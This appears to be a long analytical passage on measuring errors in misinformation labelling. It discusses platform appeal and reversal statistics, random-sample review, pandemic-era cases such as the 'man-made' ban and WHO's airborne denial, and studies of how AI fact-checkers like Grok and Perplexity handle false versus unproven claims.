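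User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has an even higher rate. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its service is needed, but they disclose how often evidence was missing. In disputes over restricted posts where the platform should have supplied the content, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those went to the user. In another 35.8% of completed cases, the platform backed down at the start, perhaps because it realised it was wrong or decided that one post was not worth an argument.

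The Oversight Board's record is even less useful as a measure of accuracy, because the Board picks its own cases. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that it also issues "summary" decisions on posts about which Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected them. A tally that included these would count many cases Meta had already conceded as defeats. The Board also sometimes decides cases on grounds other than accuracy, as the hydroxychloroquine case showed.

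### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Some labels never reach a reviewer. When the Oversight Board examined Meta's pandemic rules, page managers and group administrators in some countries could appeal a fact-checker's label within Facebook, but people with ordinary profiles had to email the fact-checker. Meta also did not evaluate the fact-checkers' performance. If most people have no easy way to contest a label, there will be few reversals even if many labels are wrong.

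Reversal rates also depend on who chooses to appeal. Someone whose post was plainly accurate has more reason to appeal than someone who knew it was false, although a person who earns money from a page may appeal against everything. On TikTok, French users won 83.6% of their misinformation appeals and Romanian users only 56.5%, but Romanians appealed against about 30% of removals and the French against about 20%. TikTok therefore restored almost exactly the same share of removed videos in both countries, about 17%, even though the appeal success rates alone make it look much less accurate in France.

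TikTok's EU totals give a rough range for the share of removals that were wrong, assuming its reviewers decided every appeal correctly. If users appealed every wrong removal, the share was 21%. If the users who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did, it was 73%. If users whose videos were wrongly removed were three times as likely to appeal as users whose videos were rightly removed, it was about 47%. Even 21% is about four times the error rate a platform should have if it removes posts only when it is 95% certain. These totals are the best evidence in any of these reports for putting a heavier burden on the labeller, at least for removals, but they cover only mistakes under TikTok's rules, as judged by TikTok.

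Most reviewers test whether a decision fitted the platform's rules. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions. Appeals Centre Europe applies the same test, along with any exceptions a platform makes on human rights grounds. In March 2026 a media organisation complained to the Centre about a TikTok video in which a newsreader appeared to describe Russian missile launches against Ukraine. Somebody had used AI to replace the newsreader's words. The Centre reports that it found the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content and should come down. It could decide this without finding out whether Russia had launched any missiles.

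Correctly applying a platform's rules can also mean upholding a wrong label. If a platform bans posts that contradict official health advice, and the advice is mistaken, a reviewer who follows the ban will uphold the removal of a true post. The failed appeal then counts in the statistics as a sign that the original verdict was accurate.

Reviewers of appeals also make mistakes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, made a video to help people recognise misinformation, and TikTok penalised it. TikTok then rejected what the charity thought was a "surefire appeal", without a meaningful explanation. It reinstated the video after Full Fact published *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* Appeal statistics would count the rejected appeal as a correct decision upheld, and a speaker without a public platform might never have got a second review.

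### The same error rate with different reversal rates

An invented example shows how much these effects matter. A platform labels 100,000 posts "false", and 5,000 of the labels are wrong, so the true error rate is 5%. If reviewers never make mistakes, then

odds of reversal = odds that a label is wrong × (share of wrong labels appealed ÷ share of correct labels appealed)

One label in 20 is wrong. If everybody is equally likely to appeal, the reversal rate is also one in 20, or 5%. If speakers with wrong labels are 40 times as likely to appeal, there are 40 appeals against wrong labels for every 19 against correct ones, and the reversal rate is 68%.

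| Who appeals | Appeals over wrong labels | Appeals over correct labels | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally (10%) | 500 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 40% of speakers with wrong labels, 1% of the rest | 2,000 | 950 | 2,000 | 68% |
| 40% of speakers with wrong labels, 20% of the rest | 2,000 | 19,000 | 2,000 | 9.5% |
| The same people, but reviewers make mistakes | 2,000 | 19,000 | 3,500 | 17% |

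In the last row, reviewers reverse only 80% of the wrong labels they review (1,600) and also reverse 10% of the correct ones (1,900). More than half of the reversals are therefore mistakes, yet the higher reversal rate makes the original labels look worse.

A platform could appear more accurate by lowering its reversal rate, either by rejecting more appeals or by making appeals so easy that thousands of people with hopeless cases appealed. A regulator who set a target for the rate would therefore reward behaviour that does not improve labels. The number of reversals is still worth publishing, because each justified reversal restores someone's post.

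### Flattering denominators

Companies themselves sometimes present reversals as a measure of accuracy. TikTok (2026) told a human rights organisation that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025, and listed this as data about "the accuracy of our moderation". That figure covers all subjects, and the same calculation for removals under the misinformation policy in the EU gives about 21%. Using either figure to measure accuracy assumes that a removal was correct if nobody appealed it or if TikTok rejected the appeal.

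Meta uses an even larger denominator. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts Meta's wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most posts are things nobody would think of removing, such as holiday photographs and birthday greetings, so this rate can be low even if a substantial share of removals are wrong. If a platform takes down 1% of all posts and 9% of those removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes 0.09% of all posts.

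The 9% in that example is close to Meta's own estimate of its error rate. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about 9% and 8% of actions were mistakes.

This is a much better measure than a reversal rate, because Meta has people re-examine samples of its decisions whether or not anyone appealed. Meta admits that these reviewers sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement, and it gives a 95% range around each estimate. But the published 91% is an average across all kinds of violation, and the figure for misinformation may be far higher or lower. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that applying the precision of spam enforcement to violence and incitement would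 be inappropriate, so Meta measures each separately. Publishing a separate figure for misinformation would be more useful in this debate than any number of appeals, though it would still count only breaches of Meta's rules, as judged by reviewers working for Meta.

### Checking a random sample

Blind review of a random sample would answer the question more directly. Researchers would mix posts that the platform had labelled with posts that it had not, remove the labels, and give the posts to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. The reviewers would judge each claim without knowing what the platform had decided.

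The reviewers would need the option of answering "unsupported" or "contested" as well as "true" or "false". They should also see only the evidence that was available when the platform acted. Otherwise they will blame a labeller for missing a study that appeared a year later, or excuse one who guessed right with no evidence.

Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 labelled posts and find 50 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish a platform that is nearly always right from one that is wrong a fifth of the time, and it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to appeal.

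The unlabelled posts matter just as much. Suppose the platform has labelled 20,000 posts, 5% of them wrongly, and left a million unlabelled, of which 1% are false. It has made 1,000 wrong labels and missed 10,000 falsehoods. Someone who checked only the labels would conclude that the platform was doing well, although it had missed about a third of the false posts. Missed falsehoods are also harder to count because they are rare among unlabelled posts. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 5,000 to 18,000. The unlabelled part of the sample therefore has to be larger or concentrate on topics where falsehoods are common.

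Science Feedback, the organisation behind the Climate Feedback site that checked John Stossel's video, has already done something similar for missed falsehoods. For its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), it collected about 3.3 million posts in October 2025 from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, covering five subjects, including health and migration. It then drew 500 posts at random for each platform and country, favouring posts with more views, and had professional fact-checkers assess them.

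Weighting by views makes sense for missed falsehoods, because a lie does more damage when more people see it. It is less clearly right for wrong labels, because a speaker with 50 followers has as much claim to an accurate verdict as one with a million. A study of labels should therefore report both the share of posts and the share of views.

Reviewers' mistakes would affect sampling too. If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a labeller who never errs will appear to be wrong about 5% of the time. Taking the majority of three reviewers would cut that to about 0.7% if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes often won't be independent, because all three will read the same few sources on a difficult claim and may be misled in the same way. Sampling works best for claims with a clear answer, and anyone who uses it on disputed science should publish how often the reviewers disagreed.

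This would be a lot of work, but manageable. Reviewing 2,000 posts twice each would take 4,000 checks, nearly a third of the number TikTok's partners did in the whole EU in six months. A platform could repeat the exercise once a year, and a regulator, rather than the platform, could choose the sample.

For AI assistants, sampling may be the only practical way to measure wrong verdicts. A speaker usually doesn't know that an assistant has told someone else her claim is false, so she can't appeal, and the developer has no reversals to report. The developer could instead randomly sample answers in which the assistant called a claim false, remove anything that identifies the user, and give the claims to outside reviewers. To count missed falsehoods as well, it would have to include answers in which the assistant accepted a claim or repeated it without comment.

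## When claims labelled false were still scientifically open

Appeal statistics miss wrong labels that a platform's own rules require. The alternative is to check how specific claims that a platform or official body called false were later assessed.

These cases divide the five positions over whether an official statement or current expert consensus is enough to call a claim false. People who take the fourth position think it usually is, while those who take the second want evidence against the claim itself. The pandemic is a hard test for both because labellers had to judge questions that scientists were still arguing about years later.

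### Facebook's ban on "man-made"

On 8 February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), which the company updated as its rules changed, listed this among the "debunked" claims, along with the claim that vaccines cause autism. Facebook warned that it might remove pages, groups and accounts that kept sharing such claims. It had consulted WHO and other health organisations, but its announcement gave no evidence about where the virus came from. News outlets repeated the verdict as fact. Michigan Public (2021), for example, wrote of posts "falsely claiming" that the virus was man-made.

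At the time, a joint team of international and Chinese experts was in China studying the virus's origin, and it did not report until March. The closest relative then known, a bat virus called RaTG13, was 96.2% similar to the new virus, but a direct ancestor would have to be more than 99% similar. Nobody had found such an ancestor in an animal or a laboratory.

On 26 May 2021, after 107 days, Facebook lifted its ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) reports that, by then, eighteen scientists had called for a deeper look at the virus's origin, outside experts had complained that WHO's team lacked access and data, and President Biden had ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate. None of this was new evidence that anyone had made the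 virus. Facebook's reason for lifting the ban had also applied when the ban began, since an investigation was already under way in February.

PolitiFact also withdrew a verdict in May 2021. In September 2020 it had rated "Pants on Fire" the virologist Li-Meng Yan's claim that the virus was man-made and came from a laboratory. Its sources included researchers who asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus. The editors removed the fact-check from their database because that assertion had become more widely disputed.

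### An engineered virus and a laboratory accident

The published wording of Facebook's rule covered only claims that the virus was man-made, not claims that a natural virus had leaked from a laboratory. Many people still remember the rule as a ban on the "lab leak" theory, which is how Axios' *Resurgence of "conspiracy theories" humbles misinformation police* described it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2023), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes three possibilities. A genetically engineered virus has deliberate edits to its genome. A laboratory-adapted virus has mutated naturally while researchers passed it repeatedly through animals or cells. A laboratory-associated incident is any accident at a research facility or during fieldwork, so it would include a scientist catching an unaltered virus while sampling bats.

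The agencies disagreed about where the virus came from. Five bodies thought people most likely caught it from an animal, while the Department of Energy and the FBI thought a laboratory-associated incident was more likely. The CIA and one other agency were undecided. But almost all thought the virus was not genetically engineered, most thought it was not laboratory-adapted, and all agreed that it was not developed as a weapon.

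The evidence against engineering is good but incomplete. Some laboratory methods leave no trace in a virus's genome, as a student at the Wuhan Institute of Virology showed in 2017, so the absence of visible edits proves little. The agencies knew of no virus at the institute close enough to have been the starting material, which is stronger evidence, but it rests partly on not finding one in a place that outsiders could not search freely.

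Later assessments have not settled the matter. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with "low confidence" and without new intelligence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). Five months later, a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, though China had still not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of its laboratories' work (World Health Organization, 2025, *WHO Scientific advisory group issues report on origins of COVID-19*). The group's chair said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory leak, but she called deliberate manipulation "largely unsupported" (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025, *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2*).

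In June 2026 the US government declassified an assessment that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in May 2020. The laboratory's analysts gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: an animal origin, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. They did not conclude that any of these had happened. Facebook could not have read this secret document, but it shows that qualified government scientists took the idea of a modified virus seriously more than eight months before the ban.

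The Office of the Director of National Intelligence treated the virus's "lab-leak origins" as established in the press statement accompanying the release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. U.S. Right to Know concluded in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* that the statement went further than the documents. That criticism carries some weight because the group has spent years pressing the government for records about a possible leak. The Statesman reported in *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* that the agencies remained divided.

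The claim that the virus came from a laboratory accident is contested, and the claim that it was engineered is much weaker. In February 2021, it would have been fair to call the "man-made" claim unsupported, but no one could show that it was false.

Treating the two claims as one can cause errors even when the verdict on the original claim is sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that the virus was modified and escaped from a laboratory, a 35% chance that a natural virus escaped from one, and a 60% chance that people caught it from animals elsewhere. "Scientists made the virus" then has a 5% chance of being true, while "the virus came from a laboratory" has a 40% chance. Software that marks the first claim false and treats the second as a rewording of it will mark the second false too.

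Automated matching can repeat this mistake thousands of times. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on about 4,000 fact-checks, an average of about 10,000 posts per fact-check. Its software looked for copies of stories that fact-checkers had already rejected. At that scale, the labeller needs to show both that the original verdict is right and that each new post makes the same claim.

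### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

In the second case, WHO itself labelled the claim false. On 11 February 2020 its director-general told a press conference that the new virus was "airborne", then took it back. He explained that he had used a "military word" and meant that the virus spread through droplets or respiratory transmission.

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of infection control during the pandemic, traces the military term "airborne" to WHO's role as an adviser on biological weapons. In that work, experts routinely treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until firm evidence lets them reclassify it. WHO's public health advice presumed that such a germ was not airborne, so the burden of proof differed between the two areas of its work.

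On 28 March WHO posted a "fact check" on Twitter with the words "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It made an exception for certain medical procedures and called the contrary claim misinformation (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022, *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*). Many scientists already thought people were probably catching the virus from fine particles hanging in the air. At the time, WHO was facing a worldwide shortage of protective equipment, and officials in some countries were using up scarce hazmat suits.

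The shortage was a good reason to tell the public to leave respirators for hospital staff, but it was not evidence about how the virus spread. WHO could have given the same advice while admitting that it did not yet know. Jeffrey's distinction between how probable a hypothesis is and what people should do about it would have helped.

Later in 2020, 239 scientists in 32 countries set out the evidence for airborne spread in an open letter. WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. That reply might have justified calling the claim "unsupported" or "contested", but not the flat denial issued in March.

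WHO then gradually changed its position. It conceded that airborne spread was possible but unlikely, and in November 2020 it began to promote ventilation without explaining why. In April 2021 it acknowledged that fine particles mattered but avoided the word "airborne". Its web page *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, updated on 23 December 2021, finally gave a clear account, almost 21 months after the tweet. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted airborne spread on its website in September 2020, withdrew the statement three days later, and acknowledged in May 2021 that inhaled particles were important.

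Neither organisation highlighted the changes at press conferences or in major campaigns. A labeller that relied on WHO and waited for a formal correction could have kept calling the claim false long after WHO no longer believed its statement. A labeller that automatically copied the CDC's website would have reversed its verdict twice within a week.

Jimenez and colleagues blame a presumption dating from 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin persuaded his profession that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. Doctors thought no major respiratory disease spread significantly this way until 1962, when researchers showed that tuberculosis did. After that, specialists generally called a disease "airborne" only if it clearly infected people in other rooms. This narrow definition makes WHO's tweet slightly more defensible as a technical statement, but few people reading it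 would have known the definition.

This history comes from one side of the dispute, since its writers include Lidia Morawska, who helped organise the open letter. They also argue that earlier acceptance would have shifted money and attention from cleaning surfaces to masks and ventilation. Greenhalgh, who also helped write the history, goes further in *How Covid-19 spreads* and attributes "tragic consequences" to the mistaken accounts. It is hard to estimate how many infections better advice would have prevented. But the dates of WHO's statements are on record, and they are enough to show that the claim was open when WHO called it misinformation.

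### The BMJ and Cochrane

Lead Stories labelled the British Medical Journal's report on Pfizer's vaccine trial "Missing Context", not "False". The report concerned Ventavia, a company that ran three of the trial's sites. According to EFF, Lead Stories gave two main reasons. It thought that the headline and other passages overstated the threat to the trial's data, and it doubted the whistleblower's credibility, partly because she had not always expressed unreserved support for COVID vaccines on social media. The article's popularity in a campaign against vaccines also influenced Lead Stories.

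The first reason could justify a label. The three sites were a small part of a trial with about 44,000 participants, and someone who read the article as proof that the whole trial was worthless would have been wrong. But Lead Stories had to show that the article gave that impression. The whistleblower's opinions about vaccines might be a reason to check her account more carefully, but they don't show whether the events she described happened. The article's popularity with campaigners is even weaker evidence of that. The journal replied in its open letter that Lead Stories had not identified any factual errors in the article.

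Facebook then made the verdict harsher. It did not usually demote posts marked "Missing Context", but under a temporary policy it demoted those about COVID-19 or vaccines. Readers who tried to share the article also saw a warning about people who repeatedly share "false information", although Lead Stories had not given the article that rating.

In November 2021, Instagram users who tried to tag Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, saw a notice that the account had repeatedly posted false content about COVID-19 or vaccines. The notice didn't identify any post, so Cochrane had nothing specific to answer, and outsiders could not tell whether Instagram objected to one of its reviews or had made a software error.

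### Different mistakes need different remedies

These cases are often grouped together as proof that fact-checking failed during the pandemic, but the labellers made several different mistakes.

| Mistake | Example | What the labeller could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an open claim false | "Man-made" in February 2021, airborne spread in March 2020 | Used "unsupported" or "contested" |
| Calling a report misleading without refuting its facts | The BMJ's article | Stated the false impression and shown that the article creates it |
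| Keeping a verdict after the evidence has changed | Airborne spread during 2021 | Dated the verdict and checked it again |
| Merging neighbouring claims | Treating a laboratory accident as a man-made virus | Written down the exact claim and labelled only posts that make it |

A heavier burden of proof on the labeller would mainly prevent the first two mistakes. It would not prevent the third, because later evidence can overturn a verdict that was well supported when it was published.

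Labellers can also judge a claim firmly while the scientific question behind it is still open, if they choose the claim carefully. In January 2025 the Daily Mail reported in a headline that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback ruled that this misrepresented the source, since the CIA had low confidence in a lab origin and still thought a natural origin possible. Science Feedback could check the headline against the agency's public statement without deciding where the virus came from.

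### Claims that stayed false

Most of the best-known claims Facebook removed have not turned out to be true. Drinking bleach does not cure COVID-19, and the vaccines do not contain microchips or make people magnetic. Waiting for a study of each new version of these claims before labelling it false would not have protected any legitimate speech, because basic chemistry and physics already gave strong evidence against them.

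Changing a verdict is not always a sign of carelessness. Rebekah Tromble, who directs an institute on data and democracy at George Washington University, defended Facebook's reversal in AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021), saying that responsible organisations decide on the best information available and stay willing to revise their decisions. Her argument is a fair defence of a dated note on what is known so far, but a weaker defence of removal, because lifting a ban months later does not give speakers back the audience they lost. It also depends on the labeller having had good evidence to begin with, which Facebook did not show in this case.

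We cannot estimate how often labellers are wrong from a few famous errors, because those cases are famous for being errors. Meta's list of banned pandemic claims allows a very rough estimate: Meta changed at least two of about 80 entries, or 2.5%. If those were the only mistakes, the list would have met even a 95% standard. But 2.5% is a minimum, because Meta abandoned the review that might have found others. The share of removed posts that were wrongly removed could be much higher or lower, depending on how many people posted each claim.

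No one seems to have systematically followed up old fact-checks on scientific claims. Researchers have instead compared fact-checkers with one another. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee et al., 2023) matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had judged, and found only one real conflict after allowing for their different rating scales. This suggests the two are consistent, but fact-checkers who consult the same experts in the same month can make the same mistake. A follow-up would have to draw old verdicts at random and check both whether the evidence justified them then and whether it still does.

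### What medical reversals can show

Medicine has better data on how often accepted beliefs fail. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019) covered more than 3,000 trials in three leading journals. It counted a reversal when a trial found that a practice already in use was no better than a simpler or older alternative. One example was using activity trackers to lose weight.

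The 396 reversals are about 13% of the trials, but many of those trials tested new treatments, which doctors had not yet adopted and so could not abandon. An earlier study, *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013), gives a more useful percentage. Of 363 articles in the New England Journal of Medicine that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

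These figures suggest that a guideline's recommendation is not enough to label a patient's doubts about a standard treatment "false". If nobody has properly tested the treatment, the guideline may be wrong, so the labeller should at least check whether there is a good trial.

Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and leading journals are more likely to publish surprising results, so the tested practices are not a random sample of medical beliefs. The figures therefore do not show that 13% or 40% of claims that contradict medical consensus are true.

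There are also many ways to contradict a consensus. Suppose that 13% of expert statements on some subject are wrong, that people post ten different claims contradicting each statement, and that one of the ten is right whenever the experts are wrong. Then only 1.3% of the contradicting claims are true. Even if experts were wrong 40% of the time, only 4% of those claims would be true.

Most reversals happened because doctors believed that something worked and a trial found that it didn't. Many popular claims against the consensus are also claims that something works, for example, that an unapproved drug treats COVID-19. If treatments that doctors adopted after long discussion often fail in trials, that is a reason to be more doubtful about a cure from a viral video.

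### How American courts treat live scientific disputes

Courts are also sometimes asked to declare a scientific claim false before scientists have agreed. In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), ONY, which made a lung medicine for premature babies, sued over a journal article that associated its product with more deaths than a competitor's. ONY argued that the writers had left out important data and reached the wrong conclusion. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case, holding that a conclusion cannot be false advertising if the data are not fraudulent, the writers describe their data and methods accurately, and there is legitimate scientific disagreement.

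The judges accepted that most scientific conclusions can in principle be proved or disproved, but said that courts are poorly equipped to do this while scientists are still disputing them. In their view, "the scientific public sits as the jury," because other researchers can test the conclusions and publish their own.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia followed this reasoning in *Pacira BioSciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* (2023). The society's journal had published articles concluding that Pacira's painkiller Exparel was no better than ordinary local anaesthetics. Pacira sued for trade libel, which covers false statements about a product, and pointed to flaws in the studies. The court treated the conclusions as legally protected opinions because the articles disclosed their methods and readers could judge those methods.

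These rulings support a limited form of the second and fifth positions. A labeller has good reason not to call a claim false if it comes from a study with open methods and specialists are still debating the question. But the courts were protecting articles written for specialists, who can read a methods section. When someone posts the same conclusion as settled fact without explaining how it was reached, readers have much less information for judging it.

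The protection for claims about open scientific questions does not cover every use of them. In *Eastman Chemical Co. v. PlastiPure, Inc.* (2014), a company had told customers that a competitor's plastic released chemicals that acted like oestrogen. Scientists disagreed about the tests, but a jury found the claims false, and the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the verdict, distinguishing a sales brochure from a journal article. A platform could therefore reasonably demand more from an advertiser than from a researcher.

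### AI systems and evidence that changes

AI systems face the same problems, and their knowledge also stops at a particular date. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from systematic reviews of medical research. It included 512 questions on which the medical consensus had changed, so an answer that was once correct would now be wrong. All eight language models they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

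Models can also fail to account for withdrawn evidence. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to assess 217 papers 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had other serious problems, but none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or other concern. They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, since a retracted paper can contain true statements, but the answers gave no indication that the evidence had been withdrawn.

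Today's assistants are much more capable and can usually search the web, which should help them keep up with changes after their training. They still have to distinguish current pages from old ones. WHO's denial of airborne spread stayed online after WHO changed its position, and news stories that repeated it are still there. If an assistant judges a claim by counting pages, a mistake that thousands of outlets reported will outweigh a correction that WHO made quietly on one web page.

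An AI system that defers to official bodies would also have trouble with the origin of COVID-19. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, so a system that followed it would have to label the animal theory false. The WHO group preferred the animal theory, and a system that treated this preference as a verdict would label the laboratory theory false. The more careful documents describe the same gap in the evidence, which is the data that China has not released. An assistant that reported this gap and named the body behind each assessment would give a more accurate answer than one that picked an authority.

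Developers could test how well a system handles such questions by limiting it to documents from before a chosen date. Given only what was public in March 2020, it should call airborne spread contested rather than false. Given documents up to the end of 2021, it should accept airborne spread as established. Given everything published up to late 2026, it should still call the claim of a laboratory accident contested. The test needs both settled and open questions, because a system that always answered "contested" would pass on the virus's origin but fail the 2021 question on airborne spread.

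## How well AI systems separate false claims from unproven ones

A high standard of proof protects speakers only if the labeller can tell when the evidence has met it. Requiring an AI system to be 95% sure that a claim is false before labelling it "false" achieves little if the system is often that sure when it has found no evidence either way. People who want labellers to prove falsity therefore assume that an AI system can distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it. People who want the standard to rise with the harm of a mistake assume that the system's probabilities are accurate. Both assumptions matter less to people who put the burden on the speaker, since they would let a labeller reject an unsupported claim anyway.

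### Grok and Perplexity on X

X users can tag an AI bot beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent from February to September 2025 to xAI's Grok and a bot run by the search company Perplexity. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

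When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false, and in the remaining third they differed less sharply. At least one bot must be wrong when they contradict each other this way, so their average error rate across all the posts they both rated was at least 6.8%.

On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. But the versions of Grok that developers can build into other software through its API did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. This suggests that part of the problem was how xAI ran the bot on X, although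 a sample of 100 posts could easily be too small to detect a gap of several percentage points.

Wack and Warren revised *Fact-check? True!* (2026) in September 2026. The new version covers 1,555,275 requests and compares ratings on 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between these rates is smaller than in the earlier version, and more than half of the narrowing came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers.

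Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Among people who asked for fact-checks on X, Republicans were more likely to use Grok and Democrats were more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

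### What accuracy means when fact-checkers disagree

If fact-checkers agree with one another only 64% of the time, even a perfect system would often disagree with them. Suppose that they choose among three ratings, that each fact-checker is right with probability *a*, that their mistakes are independent, and that a mistake is equally likely to be either of the two wrong ratings. Two fact-checkers then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

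agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)² ÷ 2

Setting this to 0.64 gives *a* ≈ 0.79, so a system that was always right would match a fact-checker only about 79% of the time. On the same assumptions, Grok's 54.5% agreement means it was right about 65% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7% means about 69%. The bots are still less accurate than the fact-checkers, but their accuracy is higher than their raw agreement rates. If the fact-checkers share some misconceptions, however, they are less accurate than their agreement with each other implies.

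Professional fact-checkers can agree much more than this, as Snopes and PolitiFact did. But those organisations pick claims they can research and may spend days on each one, whereas people on X ask about whatever they see, including jokes and vague insinuations.

Vague claims are also common in the datasets that researchers use to test AI systems. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts examined claims from 29 datasets. They found that at least half of the claims were impossible to judge properly without searching for more information, and that many were too vague to judge even with a search. One example is "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant. A system that answers "true" or "false" to such a claim is guessing, but its guess may still count as correct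 on the test.

Systems can also get good scores by learning the quirks of a dataset. In one collection of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician had the label "false". Software trained on it could learn to label a tweet "false" because it mentions a politician, without checking the claim.

Fact-checks are sometimes disputed. PolitiFact faulted Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, for stating that physics is traditionally the first award at the Nobel Prize ceremony. Caulfield disputes this criticism in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, calling the case "the Nobel Prize hallucination that wasn't." If he is right, a test based on PolitiFact's verdict would penalise an AI system for a correct answer.

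### Tests of "not enough evidence"

A system can have a high accuracy score because it declines to judge the hard claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73% of the claims it classified, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims, so it was right on only about 42% of the whole set. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, was 63% accurate and declined 10%, so it was right on about 56% of the set. Llama might suit someone who needs an answer every time, though a speaker worried about wrong labels might prefer GPT-4o.

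Declining to rule on a claim is useful only if a system does it for the right claims. The AVeriTeC collection can test this because its verdicts include "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, note that no system in a recent AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on these two verdicts. These systems mostly failed to distinguish false claims from unproven or contested ones.

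In their own experiment, published in November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues gave every system the same evidence for 300 claims, mixed with passages about other claims, and did not let the systems search. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was right on 186 claims (62%), while a model from the same family with 27 billion parameters was right on 156 (52%). The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

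The researchers also built a "Tribunal", in which two AI roles propose quotations for and against the claim and an AI auditor judges what each quotation shows. Ordinary code then works out the verdict or abstains. On its own, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims, depending on which models filled the roles, because it abstained on almost half. When it reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. That accuracy might be enough for a context note, but it would be too low for a platform that wants 95% certainty before it removes a post.

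The researchers then removed the relevant evidence, leaving only unrelated passages. A system with no other knowledge should have given no verdicts, but the models and the Tribunal still judged 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because models can retain information from training. But a labeller with a burden of production has to show its evidence, and none of the passages supported these verdicts. The models were small and available for anyone to download, so the best commercial systems might do better.

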